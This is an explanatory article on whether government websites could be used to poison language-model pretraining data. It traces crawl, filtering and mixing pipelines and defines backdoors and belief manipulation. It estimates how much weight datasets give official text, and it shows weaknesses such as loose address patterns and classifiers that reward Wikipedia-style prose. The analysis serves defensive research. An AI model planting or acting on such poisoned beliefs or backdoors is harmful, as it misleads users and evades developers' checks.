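# Government and institutional websites as targets for poisoning language-model training data

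## How a web page becomes training text, and what poisoning is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on trillions of words, most of them copied from the public web, and much of its later output about vaccines, borders or tax law originates in web pages. No one can read that much text, so the people who assemble it use shortcuts to tell good pages from bad. One shortcut is reputation. They often treat official sources, meaning websites run by governments, international bodies, universities and similar public institutions, as safer or better than the rest of the web.

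If official pages carry special weight, someone who alters them might also alter the models trained on them. Computer scientists call deliberate tampering with training data "data poisoning". Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that research on poisoning web text has mostly focused on Wikipedia and similar well-known collections. Evidence about official sites therefore has to come from several lines of research.

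### From crawl to finished model

A national health agency's website might have a page that gives the childhood vaccination schedule, with a public comment box underneath.

A web page's path into training data usually begins with a crawl, in which software follows links across the web and stores a copy of each page it reaches. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation whose public archive supplies most open training datasets, releases a new crawl about once a month. Its August 2026 crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to its announcement *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Each copy preserves the page as it was when the software reached it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that Wikipedia moderators may revert a malicious edit within minutes, but a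 snapshot taken before they do will still contain it. Some datasets, mainly of images, are instead distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time.

The stages after the crawl vary between developers, but according to *FLUX* (2026), which describes one such pipeline, existing pipelines share largely the same core design. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, documents a pipeline in detail, with figures that show roughly how much material is discarded.

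Text extraction turns the stored page code into plain text and removes menus, buttons and layout. The vaccination schedule stays in the text. Graf and colleagues simulated the process and found that the comments below the schedule usually stay too. Advertisements that websites load from outside networks do not appear in the extracted text.

Rule-based filters then delete pages that show crude signs of junk: an address on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, too few or too many words, too many symbols, or heavy repetition. A language filter predicts each page's language and keeps only pages in the languages the developer wants. For Olmo 3 that meant English, so the filter would have removed the same agency's page in Finnish. Together, the two kinds of filter cut 252.6 billion captured documents to 38.8 billion.

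The team's 104 crawls held many pages several times over, so it deduplicated them by deleting exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recurred across documents. This left 9.7 billion documents. Where a page existed in several near-identical versions, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date. If someone changes a single number in the vaccination schedule, the altered page is a near-copy of the original, and this rule would keep the altered page because its crawl date is later. If a later crawl picks up a correction, the corrected page would replace the altered one in the same way.

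Next, a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, ranks what remains. The Olmo 3 team trained theirs to favour text that resembles chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to forum questions, using a sample of ordinary web text as the contrast. Such a score depends on a document's wording and does not account for who runs the site or whether the text is true. *CORTEX* (2026), which compares its own pipeline with four well-known ones, lists no assessment of factual accuracy for DCLM and C4, and at best a partial one for FineWeb and Nemotron-CC. Developers sometimes use official text as training examples for a classifier. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on Polish models, describes a document classifier trained partly on academic repositories and on government and legal texts. Such a classifier may give government pages a large advantage if it decides which documents stay,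 but gives them none if it only sorts documents by subject. Some developers also use an allowlist, which admits pages because of their address.

Mixing sets how much of each kind of text the model will train on. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different blends and used the models' test scores to choose the proportions. This increased the share of science and software pages. The team then repeated the best-scoring documents within each topic. *Olmo 3* gives an example in which the bottom 40 per cent of documents by quality are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. The health agency's page could therefore be removed or repeated seven times, depending on the score its prose receives.

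About 3.15 billion web documents went into the final mix, roughly one in eighty of those captured. The chance that any particular page's text was included was higher than that, because many of the discarded documents were copies of pages that were kept.

The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Olmo 3's pretraining mix held 5.9 trillion tokens. A much shorter stage called midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens. Of those, 22.5 per cent came from a high-quality subset of the same web text, so a page that scored well could be used in both stages.

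Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show it example conversations, train it on comparisons between better and worse answers, and reward it for good results. They choose or generate most of this material themselves. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that an outsider can reach pretraining by placing text on the web, whereas tampering with later stages takes access that ordinary web users lack. The concern about official websites is therefore mainly about pretraining.

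### What counts as poisoning

The software-security organisation OWASP lists data poisoning among the main risks to language-model applications. Its entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, defines data poisoning as manipulating training data, at any stage, to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. Applied to websites, this means deliberately changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

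Attackers mostly want either to plant a backdoor or to manipulate a model's beliefs. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Belief manipulation has no trigger and shifts what a model asserts or prefers on ordinary questions, so it can affect everyone who asks them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested both kinds of attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Their examples of belief manipulation are a model that always recommends HP printers over Epson ones and a model that states that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

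"Belief" is shorthand here, and researchers use different standards for it. Zhang and colleagues counted their attack a success if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call a belief deep only if the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true claims.

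For official sources, belief manipulation is a more natural worry than backdoors. Placing a backdoor on a ministry's website does little beyond improving its chance of getting into the dataset, whereas a false claim about vaccines might also benefit from the ministry's name. The number of documents that suffices for a backdoor is a poor guide to the number needed to change a belief, because almost nothing else on the web contains the backdoor's trigger, while a false vaccination schedule competes with every accurate copy of the real one.

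The few real cases of poisoning come from a different kind of system, one that keeps learning from new input after release. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016, along with attacks on Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale training dataset. One explanation they offered was that researchers had mostly assumed the attacker's text was already in the dataset, without asking how it got there.

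Most influence over training data is lawful. When a ministry publishes a page defending its own policy, crawlers may collect the page and a model may come to repeat the ministry's view. This is not poisoning, even if the ministry hopes models will pick up the text, because it is stating its own view under its own name, where readers expect to find it. Common Crawl offers site owners a free guide to staying visible in the crawls used for AI training.

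A change to a page is tampering when the person who makes it has no authority to do so. An intruder who rewrites an agency's vaccination schedule is tampering, and so is an employee who slips in a change that nobody approved. User comments are harder to classify because anyone may post them, so each one seems legitimate. But Graf and colleagues point out that current pipelines mostly judge documents whole and do not separate a site's own content from what its users add. A stream of comments written for the crawler to collect, not for the agency or its readers, should count as poisoning even if every comment obeys the site's rules. No one can tell which of these happened by testing the finished model, because a model that repeats a claim from a ministry's page gives the same answer whether the minister or an intruder wrote it.

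### One claim in four parts

The claim at issue is that someone could change what a model believes or values by changing what official websites say. It contains four separate claims, and each can be false while the others are true:

- Official text gets extra weight. The natural measure is the weight ratio, a source's share of the final training mix divided by its share of the raw crawl. A ratio of 1 means no favour.
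- People who should not be able to change official text can change it.
- The change survives into the dataset.
- Enough of it survives to alter a model.

The attack could work even if developers gave official sites no extra weight. But those sites would then be one target among millions, and probably an awkward one, so extra weight would be the main reason to single them out. A site's reputation is not enough to show that it gets this weight. Zhang and colleagues remark that developers often give Wikipedia added weight, but in *Olmo 3* Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up about 0.04 per cent of the tokens both before and after mixing. Academic PDFs did rise, from roughly 10 per cent of the available text to 13.6 per cent of the mix. The Olmo 3 team gathered them with a crawler that started from academic sites and paper repositories.

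On survival, Graf and colleagues supply a useful piece of arithmetic. They estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the final dataset, as a product:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(crawl and extraction keep it) × P(filters keep it)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the steps before it. For public comments across the web, the product is about 0.13 per cent. This is an average across all kinds of sites, based on one filtering pipeline, so the figure for official sites could be much higher or lower.

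The same caution applies to the four-part claim as a whole, because its parts may not be independent. Multiplying the average figures for weight and access will overstate the danger if the official pages with the most weight are also the best guarded, and understate it if trusted addresses also host open upload portals.

### Three places where trust can sit

People who say that AI trusts government websites may mean any of three things.

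People who say that a language model trusts official websites may mean one of three things. They may mean that its developers trust these sites, as shown by which sites they include in the training data and which documents they repeat. They may mean that the model learns more from a reputable document than from a less reputable one that appears equally often in training. Or they may mean that the finished model follows the official document when a search tool gives it conflicting ones.

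Researchers have studied learning and reading separately, and their results seem to conflict because the experiments changed different things. On learning, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements marked with one of two random tags, one reliably attached to true statements and the other to false ones. In later training, the model absorbed new statements more readily when they had the tag for true statements. Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in more realistic documents. They trained a large model further on documents containing false claims and varied whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. The citations made no difference to how well the model absorbed the claims.

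When a model reads a claim rather than training on it, the claim's source can affect whether the model accepts it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people and places, each with a named source. The models tended to favour government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models followed a false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user stated it as a belief.

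These findings can all be true. Schuster and colleagues put the source's name beside the claim in the prompt and did not change the model. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on some 40,000 documents, in which the institution's name was one detail among many. A source label may therefore influence a model when it appears in the prompt but not when it appears in training documents. In ordinary pretraining, developers usually use the extracted text without its web address, so the label may be missing altogether, including the ".gov" that reassured a dataset builder.

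A training pipeline can favour official text even if the model has no preference for it. If developers repeat a page seven times, the model trains on it seven times, whoever wrote it. Proof that pipelines favour official text would therefore not show whether models do, and a model's deference to official sources in a prompt is not evidence that official pages were common in its training data.

The remedies also differ. A tampered page can mislead a model with a search tool as soon as the model retrieves it, without entering any dataset, and the agency can stop this by restoring the original. If a model has already been pretrained on the tampered text, restoring the page doesn't change the model, and removing the effect may require retraining it from scratch.

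## Measuring how much official text a dataset admits by name

If a developer has published what went into its training mix, researchers can test whether official text gets extra weight. They calculate the weight ratio, which compares official text's share of the mix with its share of the crawl. Both shares depend on identifying official text, usually by its web address or by the name of the collection it came in. Measuring the weight that quality classifiers add takes a different method.

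### Official sites' share of the crawl

Common Crawl publishes page counts for each top-level domain, the last part of a web address. Its March 2025 crawl held 12.0 million pages, or 0.44 per cent of all addresses captured, under .gov, which is reserved for governments in the United States. Pages under .edu, used mostly by American universities, made up another 1.20 per cent. In Common Crawl's yearly figures, .gov and the US military's .mil together account for 0.43 per cent of pages in 2025 and 0.44 per cent in early 2026.

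The share of US government text in the crawls was 1.69 per cent in 2014 and 0.28 per cent in 2018, so a dataset built from 2014 crawls would start with a proportion of such text six times that of one built from 2018 crawls. The crawl share used in a weight ratio therefore has to come from the same crawls as the dataset.

These figures also leave out most of the world's governments. Japanese ministries use addresses ending in .go.jp, which the table counts under .jp, and it counts Canadian departments under .ca. Finding these sites requires counting by host. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has a copy of Common Crawl's index that lists each page's host and language, and anyone can query it without downloading the pages. Compiling a reliable list of official hosts is harder than doing the count.

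Language can also distort the ratio. Suppose half the pages in a crawl are in English, including every .gov page. A filter that keeps only English pages would double the .gov share, giving a weight ratio of 2, even though nobody had favoured government text. The fair comparison for an English dataset is with the English part of the crawl.

Page counts also only approximate amounts of text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is an early audit of C4, a dataset of about 156 billion tokens made from the April 2019 crawl. It found .gov among the dataset's 25 largest top-level domains. The .mil domain fell outside the top 25, with 33.9 million tokens from 58,394 pages, or roughly one token in 4,600. Those pages averaged 580 tokens each, against 427 for the whole dataset, so a page count would understate the military's share of the text by about a quarter.

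C4 had no list of favoured sites. Its filters applied to all publishers and removed, for example, very short documents, lines without closing punctuation and pages containing banned words. Some of the official text that remained came from addresses that don't look official. The largest single site in C4 was patents.google.com. Patents are official records, but a count of .gov addresses would miss these because Google hosts them. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so much of their text is probably machine-translated.

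### An allowlist chosen for copyright reasons

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built *MixtureVitae*, an open dataset of 211.1 billion tokens intended to keep legal risk low. For part of it, they searched existing web datasets for addresses matching a list of about 35 patterns for governments and international bodies. The patterns cover .gov and .mil, as well as Canadian, Japanese and German federal sites, the European Union's europa.eu and a range of Latin American government portals. This list has no general pattern for universities.

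The dataset includes around 11 billion tokens from what the paper calls "non-federal US government sources". A weight ratio for them works out as follows:

- Share of the mix: 11 ÷ 211.1 = 5.2 per cent.
- Share of the crawl, taking all of .gov and .mil: 0.44 per cent.
- Weight ratio: 5.2 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 12.

The ratio of 12 could be too low or too high, depending on what the 11 billion tokens contain. If they come only from American state, city and county sites under .gov, the true ratio is above 12, because the crawl share of 0.44 per cent also includes federal pages. But most of the patterns on the list are for foreign governments. If the 11 billion tokens include those sites, the crawl share should include them too. At a crawl share of 2 per cent the ratio would be 2.6, and it would fall to 1 only if the share reached 5.2 per cent. The calculation also compares tokens with pages. It supports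 the conclusion that the dataset gives government sites extra weight, but the ratio could easily be off by a factor of several.

A dataset can also have a high ratio but contain fairly little official text. MixtureVitae has 11 billion tokens from .gov and .mil, and its ratio is high largely because its licensing rules exclude most of the ordinary web. A mix the size of Olmo 3's, 5.9 trillion tokens, would contain about 26 billion such tokens at a ratio of 1.

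Nguyen and colleagues admitted government text for legal reasons. Works by US federal employees generally carry no copyright. For other governments' pages, they rely on the American doctrine of fair use and on European exceptions for text and data mining. They argue that governments publish to inform the public and that a free dataset is unlikely to harm any market for government web pages. To lower the legal risk further, they dropped government pages containing phrases such as "All Rights Reserved". These criteria don't test whether a page is accurate. The list includes the portals of the Dutch and Russian governments, and the copyright argument applies equally to both. A second list, of sites with open licences, includes Wikipedia and Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans of films and games.

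This matters for judging the poisoning risk, because a team that picks a source for its licence has no particular reason to check what the pages claim. The team's experiments didn't test those claims either. Removing all the web text from the mix lowered a model's score on school mathematics problems from 0.47 to 0.41 and barely changed its coding score, but the team did not remove the government pages alone, so the results can't show whether those pages improved the models.

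The team also deliberately kept near-duplicates that appeared in different source datasets, reasoning that variations in style and formatting help a model generalise. A government page that several of those datasets had collected could therefore enter the mix several times, which may have increased its weight.

### Addresses as a test of identity

Nguyen and colleagues report that some spam websites pose as .gov sites. Two of the researchers checked that each domain on the government list belonged to a government by viewing it live or in the Internet Archive. After running the search, they reviewed the results by hand, removed spam sites with similar names and added them to a blocklist.

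The spam is a reason to distinguish between kinds of address pattern. A pattern that matches only a government-controlled ending, such as .gov, relies on the registry to refuse outsiders. Some patterns on the MixtureVitae list are looser and match a fragment such as ".gov." or ".gouv." anywhere in an address. This accommodates the different ways governments arrange their addresses, but the fragment doesn't establish who runs the site. The team's manual review made up for this weakness. Someone who reused the patterns without the review or the blocklist would be exposed to it.

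Patterns can also miss the sites they are meant to match. The printed list contains ".un/", presumably meant for the United Nations, which publishes under .org. Even a correct match identifies only who controls the domain, and someone else may have written the text on it.

### Official collections in the Common Pile

Some dataset builders skip the address test and take in whole official archives. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, again for copyright reasons. Five of the sources are official records:

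- GovInfo, the US Government Publishing Office's archive, with 2.7 million documents including congressional hearings and budget reports.
- Regulations.gov, from which the team took documents that federal agencies had published.
- American patents and patent applications.
- 6.7 million court cases.
- Hansard, the record of debates in the British parliament and the devolved legislatures.

The team then chose how many passes to make over each source during training on one trillion tokens. The average over the whole cleaned collection was 2.17 passes. Dividing a source's number of passes by 2.17 gives a weight ratio for the mixing step alone, with the cleaned collection used in place of the crawl.

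| Source | Cleaned size (GB) | Passes | Share of training mix | Weight ratio at mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 661.1 | 0.25 | 4.13% | 0.1 |
| Court opinions | 77.5 | 1 | 1.94% | 0.5 |
| GovInfo | 36.1 | 0.25 | 0.23% | 0.1 |
| Hansard | 9.6 | 6 | 1.44% | 2.8 |
| Regulations.gov | 5.1 | 6 | 0.76% | 2.8 |

Together the five made up 43 per cent of the cleaned text but only 8.5 per cent of the training mix. The team reduced the weight of official records mostly by cutting patents.

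The two sources that gained, Hansard and Regulations.gov, did so for a rather weak reason. They were too small to test by the team's own threshold, and Kandpal and colleagues assumed that such small sources were of high quality and gave them six passes each. For each larger source, they trained a small model and set the source's weight according to the model's scores on tests of general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. GovInfo and the patents were large enough to test and ended up with a quarter of a pass each, meaning training used only a quarter of their text. For the final phase of training, the team used 37.5 billion tokens from sources it rated highly, which included a recipe site but none of the five official collections.

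These ratios depend on the starting point, as the crawl-based ones do. Hansard's ratio would be about 11 if measured against the raw collection, before cleaning. Most of the raw collection was computer code, and the team discarded roughly 95 per cent of that code, which raised every other source's share.

The team also screened text admitted by name less closely. It applied a general text-quality classifier to its web pages but to none of the five official collections. It removed boilerplate and duplicates from GovInfo documents but did not filter them for language, length or toxicity. However, a named collection is a narrower target than a whole government domain. The GovInfo and Regulations.gov documents came through the sites' own bulk-access services, and the patents and Hansard came from datasets that Google and an independent parsing project maintain. Someone who altered an agency's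 news page would not reach the Common Pile through any of these.

A stricter licensing rule can push the official share much higher. Kandpal and colleagues describe another dataset, KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents because its makers rejected even the share-alike licence that Wikipedia uses. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on the Common Pile mix beat one trained on KL3M on every test. A developer worried about lawsuits might still copy KL3M's balance, but one who cares mainly about performance would have little reason to.

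### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Official sites might also gain an advantage earlier, if the crawler visits them more. That would raise their share of the crawl, so the weight ratio would not reflect it.

Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, explained the selection process on the project's mailing list in reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, and Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*. The number of pages taken from a domain depends on its harmonic centrality, which measures how close it is, in links, to the rest of the web:

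H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain y to domain x, and the sum runs over all other domains. A domain that links directly to x adds 1, and a domain two links away adds a half. A health ministry that thousands of hospitals, charities and newspapers link to will score well even if no one has classified it as official.

Within each domain, the software ranks pages by a score that rises with the time since the last visit and falls if the page has returned an error or the crawler has stopped finding links to it. It takes pages from the top until it reaches the domain's limit. In March 2025, .gov hosts had an average of 445 captured pages, against 59 for hosts in general. This could be because government sites get generous limits or because they are bigger. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, which lists the 1,000 highest-ranked domains, is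 a starting point for checking a particular agency.

Other rules can reduce how much official text a dataset contains. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive because its crawler obeys site owners' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers. The crawler also returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, according to a post on measuring coverage (Common Crawl, 2026). An old statute or a finished inquiry report may therefore be missing from the latest crawl but present in several earlier ones. A single month's count could understate how much official text is available to a dataset built from many crawls.

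### Publishers that block crawlers

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found a sharp increase in websites blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023. If newspapers block them and ministries don't, official sites should make up more of what remains. Suppose a pool of reputable text is 60 per cent news and 40 per cent official. If half the news disappears and the amount of official text stays the same, the official share rises to 57 per cent.

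No such rise is visible in the crawl as a whole. The combined share of .gov and .mil was 0.48 per cent in 2022, before the surge in blocking, and 0.44 per cent in 2024, and it has stayed at about that level since. The .edu share fell from 1.49 per cent in 2022 to 0.87 per cent in early 2026. One likely explanation is that the crawler replaces blocked pages with pages from other sites, most of which are neither newspapers nor governments. The official share could still have risen among the pages that pass quality filtering, since filters may discard the replacement pages more readily, but counts by top-level domain can't show whether it did.

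Figures for other countries over this period need more care. Common Crawl reported in an erratum that a configuration error kept a number of domains with two-level country endings, such as .co.uk, out of some crawls between September 2022 and October 2023. The shares of .uk, .au and .br all fell in 2023 to less than half their 2021 levels and recovered in 2024, but the recovery was probably not a response to blocking.

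Publishers' objections may have a larger effect through dataset design than through the crawl. The Common Pile and MixtureVitae were both built to avoid text whose owners might object or sue, and government text is among the largest remaining sources.

### Models with undisclosed training mixes

These calculations need a published mix, and both datasets come from open research projects that trained fairly small models, with at most 7 billion parameters. To do the same for a closed model, an outsider would need the developer to disclose what share of the training tokens came from official sites, or at least which sites it admitted by name and how often it repeated them.

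Broader disclosures don't fill that gap. A post on Common Crawl's blog cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report that found that 64 per cent of 47 language models were trained on filtered versions of the archive. The post also puts these versions' share of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 at over 80 per cent. Such a figure shows that official pages could have entered the training data, but the weight ratio could still be well below 1 if the filters removed most government prose, or well above 1 if the developer repeated it. Any statement in 2025 or 2026 that a model learned from "publicly available web data" leaves the ratio just as uncertain, because the description covers every ministry's website and every spam site that imitates one.

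## Checking whether quality filters favour official text

If a quality classifier scores government prose highly, it will keep a larger share of that prose than of other text. This gives official text extra weight in the dataset, and checking an allowlist won't reveal it. Quality classifiers are also widely used. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 applied them to training data that they never published.

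### How builders make a quality classifier

The builders collect examples of text they consider good, train a small model to recognise more of it, and discard documents that the model scores below a chosen threshold. The model has to be small because running a large one over billions of pages would cost too much.

FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token English dataset that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. Its makers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, rate the educational quality of 460,000 random pages from one crawl on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained a model with about 110 million parameters to predict those ratings and used it to score all of FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that keeping documents that score 3 or more leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent of the dataset, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, or 36 per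 cent.

The DCLM classifier, from *DataComp-LM* by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), is simpler and uses a different idea of good text. It compares a document's words and word pairs with a reference collection. According to *Nemotron-CC* by Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), that collection contains example instructions with their answers and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Most of the collection is conversations with GPT-4. A high DCLM score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer, much as with the Olmo 3 classifier.

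Both models receive only a page's text. A page may name the agency that published it, and a word such as "department" may move the score a little, but any site can use the same words. The FineWeb-Edu model takes in at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Unless the builder splits long documents, a 200-page inquiry report gets its score from the title page and foreword, and the figures in the annex don't affect the score.

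*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose training data includes FineWeb-Edu text from crawls between 2021 and 2025, so one Llama model's ratings of educational value still affect which text newer models are trained on.

### Filters as a hidden choice of topics and formats

A quality filter might improve a model by picking the better documents of every kind, or just by keeping more of some kinds of page than others. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Organize the Web*. Their tool, WebOrganizer, sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. They applied it to 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models of about a billion parameters on different selections from that text. They then averaged each model's scores on nine tests of knowledge and common sense.

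Models trained on randomly selected documents scored 51.6 per cent, and those trained on FineWeb-Edu's highest-scoring documents scored 54.2. The team then drew documents at random again, but in the proportions of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter had produced. Models trained on this selection scored 53.8 per cent, recovering 84 per cent of the filter's gain. Matching the DCLM classifier's proportions recovered only 35 per cent of its gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, this method recovered 73 per cent of the gain for FineWeb-Edu and 56 per cent for DCLM.

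So most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit comes from the kinds of page it keeps, while DCLM's depends more on which documents it picks within each kind. But these are shares of the gain in test scores, not of the filters' decisions. Models trained on the real FineWeb-Edu selection were much worse at predicting ordinary web text than models trained on the imitation, which suggests that FineWeb-Edu's filter is also highly selective within each kind of page.

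Wettig and colleagues also report how much each filter raised or lowered the share of every topic and format. The rows below show the topics and formats closest to what public institutions publish. Each figure is a weight ratio for the filtering step alone.

| Kind of page | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| *Formats* | | |
| Knowledge articles | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Academic writing | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 1.3 | 2.4 |
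| Structured data, such as tables and glossaries | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Organisations' news and press releases | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Transcripts, including court hearings | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Legal notices | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| *Topics* | | |
| Science and technology | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Health | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Politics | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Crime and law | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Finance and business, including taxes | 0.5 | 0.8 |

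Each filter kept about 15 per cent of the tokens, so a value of 4.2 means that roughly 63 per cent of the text in knowledge articles survived, and a value of 0.3 means that about 5 per cent of the text in legal notices did. Multiplying a topic's value by a format's doesn't give a valid figure for pages that combine the two. For a health article under FineWeb-Edu, the result would be 9.2, but the highest possible value, for a kind of page that survived in full, is 6.7.

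The "Legal notices" label covers terms of service and privacy policies, so it is a poor guide to how the classifiers score statutes. The tables category includes dictionaries, and the team's rule-based filters had removed the messiest pages before either classifier scored anything, which may explain why tables seem to do better than expected.

### Official domains in the Nemotron-CC comparison

The two classifiers mostly choose different pages, which suggests that they measure different things. Su and colleagues ran both on a single crawl from 2021. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, both classifiers agreed on only 10.1 per cent. When the team ranked web domains by their number of highly rated documents, only 368 domains appeared in the top 1,000 for both classifiers.

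The published table shows the top 20 domains for each classifier. The US National Institutes of Health, nih.gov, ranks 7th for FineWeb-Edu with 10,624 documents and 8th for DCLM with 9,091. NASA ranks 17th for FineWeb-Edu with 4,615 documents and is missing from DCLM's top 20. This difference may mean very little, because the 20th domain on the DCLM list had 4,655 documents, so NASA could have had the same number under both classifiers and still not made DCLM's top 20. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, abs.gov.au, and adidasshoesoutletwholesale.com are both in the top 1,000 for FineWeb-Edu only.

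These ranks are based on document counts, so a site with enough pages will rank highly even if the filter rejects most of them. The NIH runs PubMed, which holds abstracts of millions of papers, so volume probably explains part of its position. Outside researchers wrote those abstracts, so they are outside text that the agency hosts, not its own. Comparing the two lists avoids the problem of volume, since both come from the same crawl. NIH pages make up about 0.21 per cent of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly and 0.12 per cent of those that DCLM's did. FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore favours NIH pages more than DCLM's does, but the comparison can't show whether either favours them over similar pages on other sites.

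A page that one quality classifier rates poorly can still be selected if the dataset's builder combines several classifiers. For the Nemotron-CC dataset, Su and colleagues gave each document the highest of its scores from three classifiers, so one good score was enough. In their tests, this raised the share of text rated as high quality to 25 per cent, from 11 per cent with the DCLM classifier alone. They then had a language model turn the best documents into summaries, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs, which produced 1.5 trillion tokens from about 450 billion. They did not check whether the rewritten versions were accurate. A page that scores well in such a pipeline can enter the training data in several forms, along with any errors it contains.

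### When style stands in for quality

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how the score changes when only the presentation changes. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Mean scores from two Nemotron-CC classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. In a second experiment, with 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, the mean FineWeb-Edu score rose in every area.

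Most of the rewritten documents would still fail at a threshold of 3, but rewriting moved 6 or 7 per cent of them from rejection to acceptance (the paper gives both figures). That is a large effect for a filter that passes so little text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 8.3 per cent of FineWeb's tokens scored at least 3 before 2022, and 9.7 per cent since.

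Part of the problem seems to come from the original ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to score 100 documents by the same criteria as the large model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The pair had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

The rewriting may have improved the documents, which could justify some of the rise. Clear, neutral paragraphs may well be easier to learn from, and a tidier opening fits more substance into the 512 tokens that the classifier receives. However, the instructions ruled out adding facts, and the classifier does not check the facts already there. A false account of a vaccine's side effects would presumably gain as much from the rewriting as a true one.

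Classifiers give weight to writing style, so an agency that writes in a neutral, explanatory style benefits, and a small factual change to one of its pages would hardly move the score. But anyone can copy that style on any site, whereas an allowlist gives weight to addresses, which outsiders can't easily obtain. If official text gained all its weight from classifiers, an attacker would have much less reason to target official sites in particular.

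### Explanations, forms and tables

Official prose may score well because much of it explains things. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) classified pages from more than 90 crawls and found the largest proportions of high-quality text in science, health and law. Explanatory and news articles about science and health were the most likely to rate well. A health agency's guide to measles closely fits that description.

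But public bodies also publish forms, notices, tables and statements about themselves. *AboutMe* (2024) used websites' self-descriptions to compare how filters treat different publishers. It found that individuals scored higher on average than organisations on every model-based filter. A set of rule-based filters also removed a slightly larger share of organisations (28.3 per cent) than of individuals (25.9 per cent). The organisations included businesses, so this is only indirect evidence about governments.

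Rule-based filters may remove much official text before any classifier scores it. Parmar and colleagues discarded documents if digits made up more than 15 per cent of the characters, if more than 85 per cent of the lines lacked closing punctuation, or if the text ran past 100,000 words. These rules could exclude a table of monthly unemployment figures for its digits, a list of filing deadlines for its missing punctuation, and a full inquiry report for its length.

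Dataset builders differ a lot in how strictly they apply such rules. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, relaxed a standard set and kept 34.2 billion of their 39.1 billion documents, whereas the standard set would have kept 12.7 billion. They were stricter about pages built from a template, such as tax-rate pages that differ only by jurisdiction, and removed many of these as duplicates. Official sites publish many such pages, one for each school inspected or district surveyed. Su and colleagues exempted high-scoring documents from the rules altogether, after finding that the usual filters removed 18 per cent of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly.

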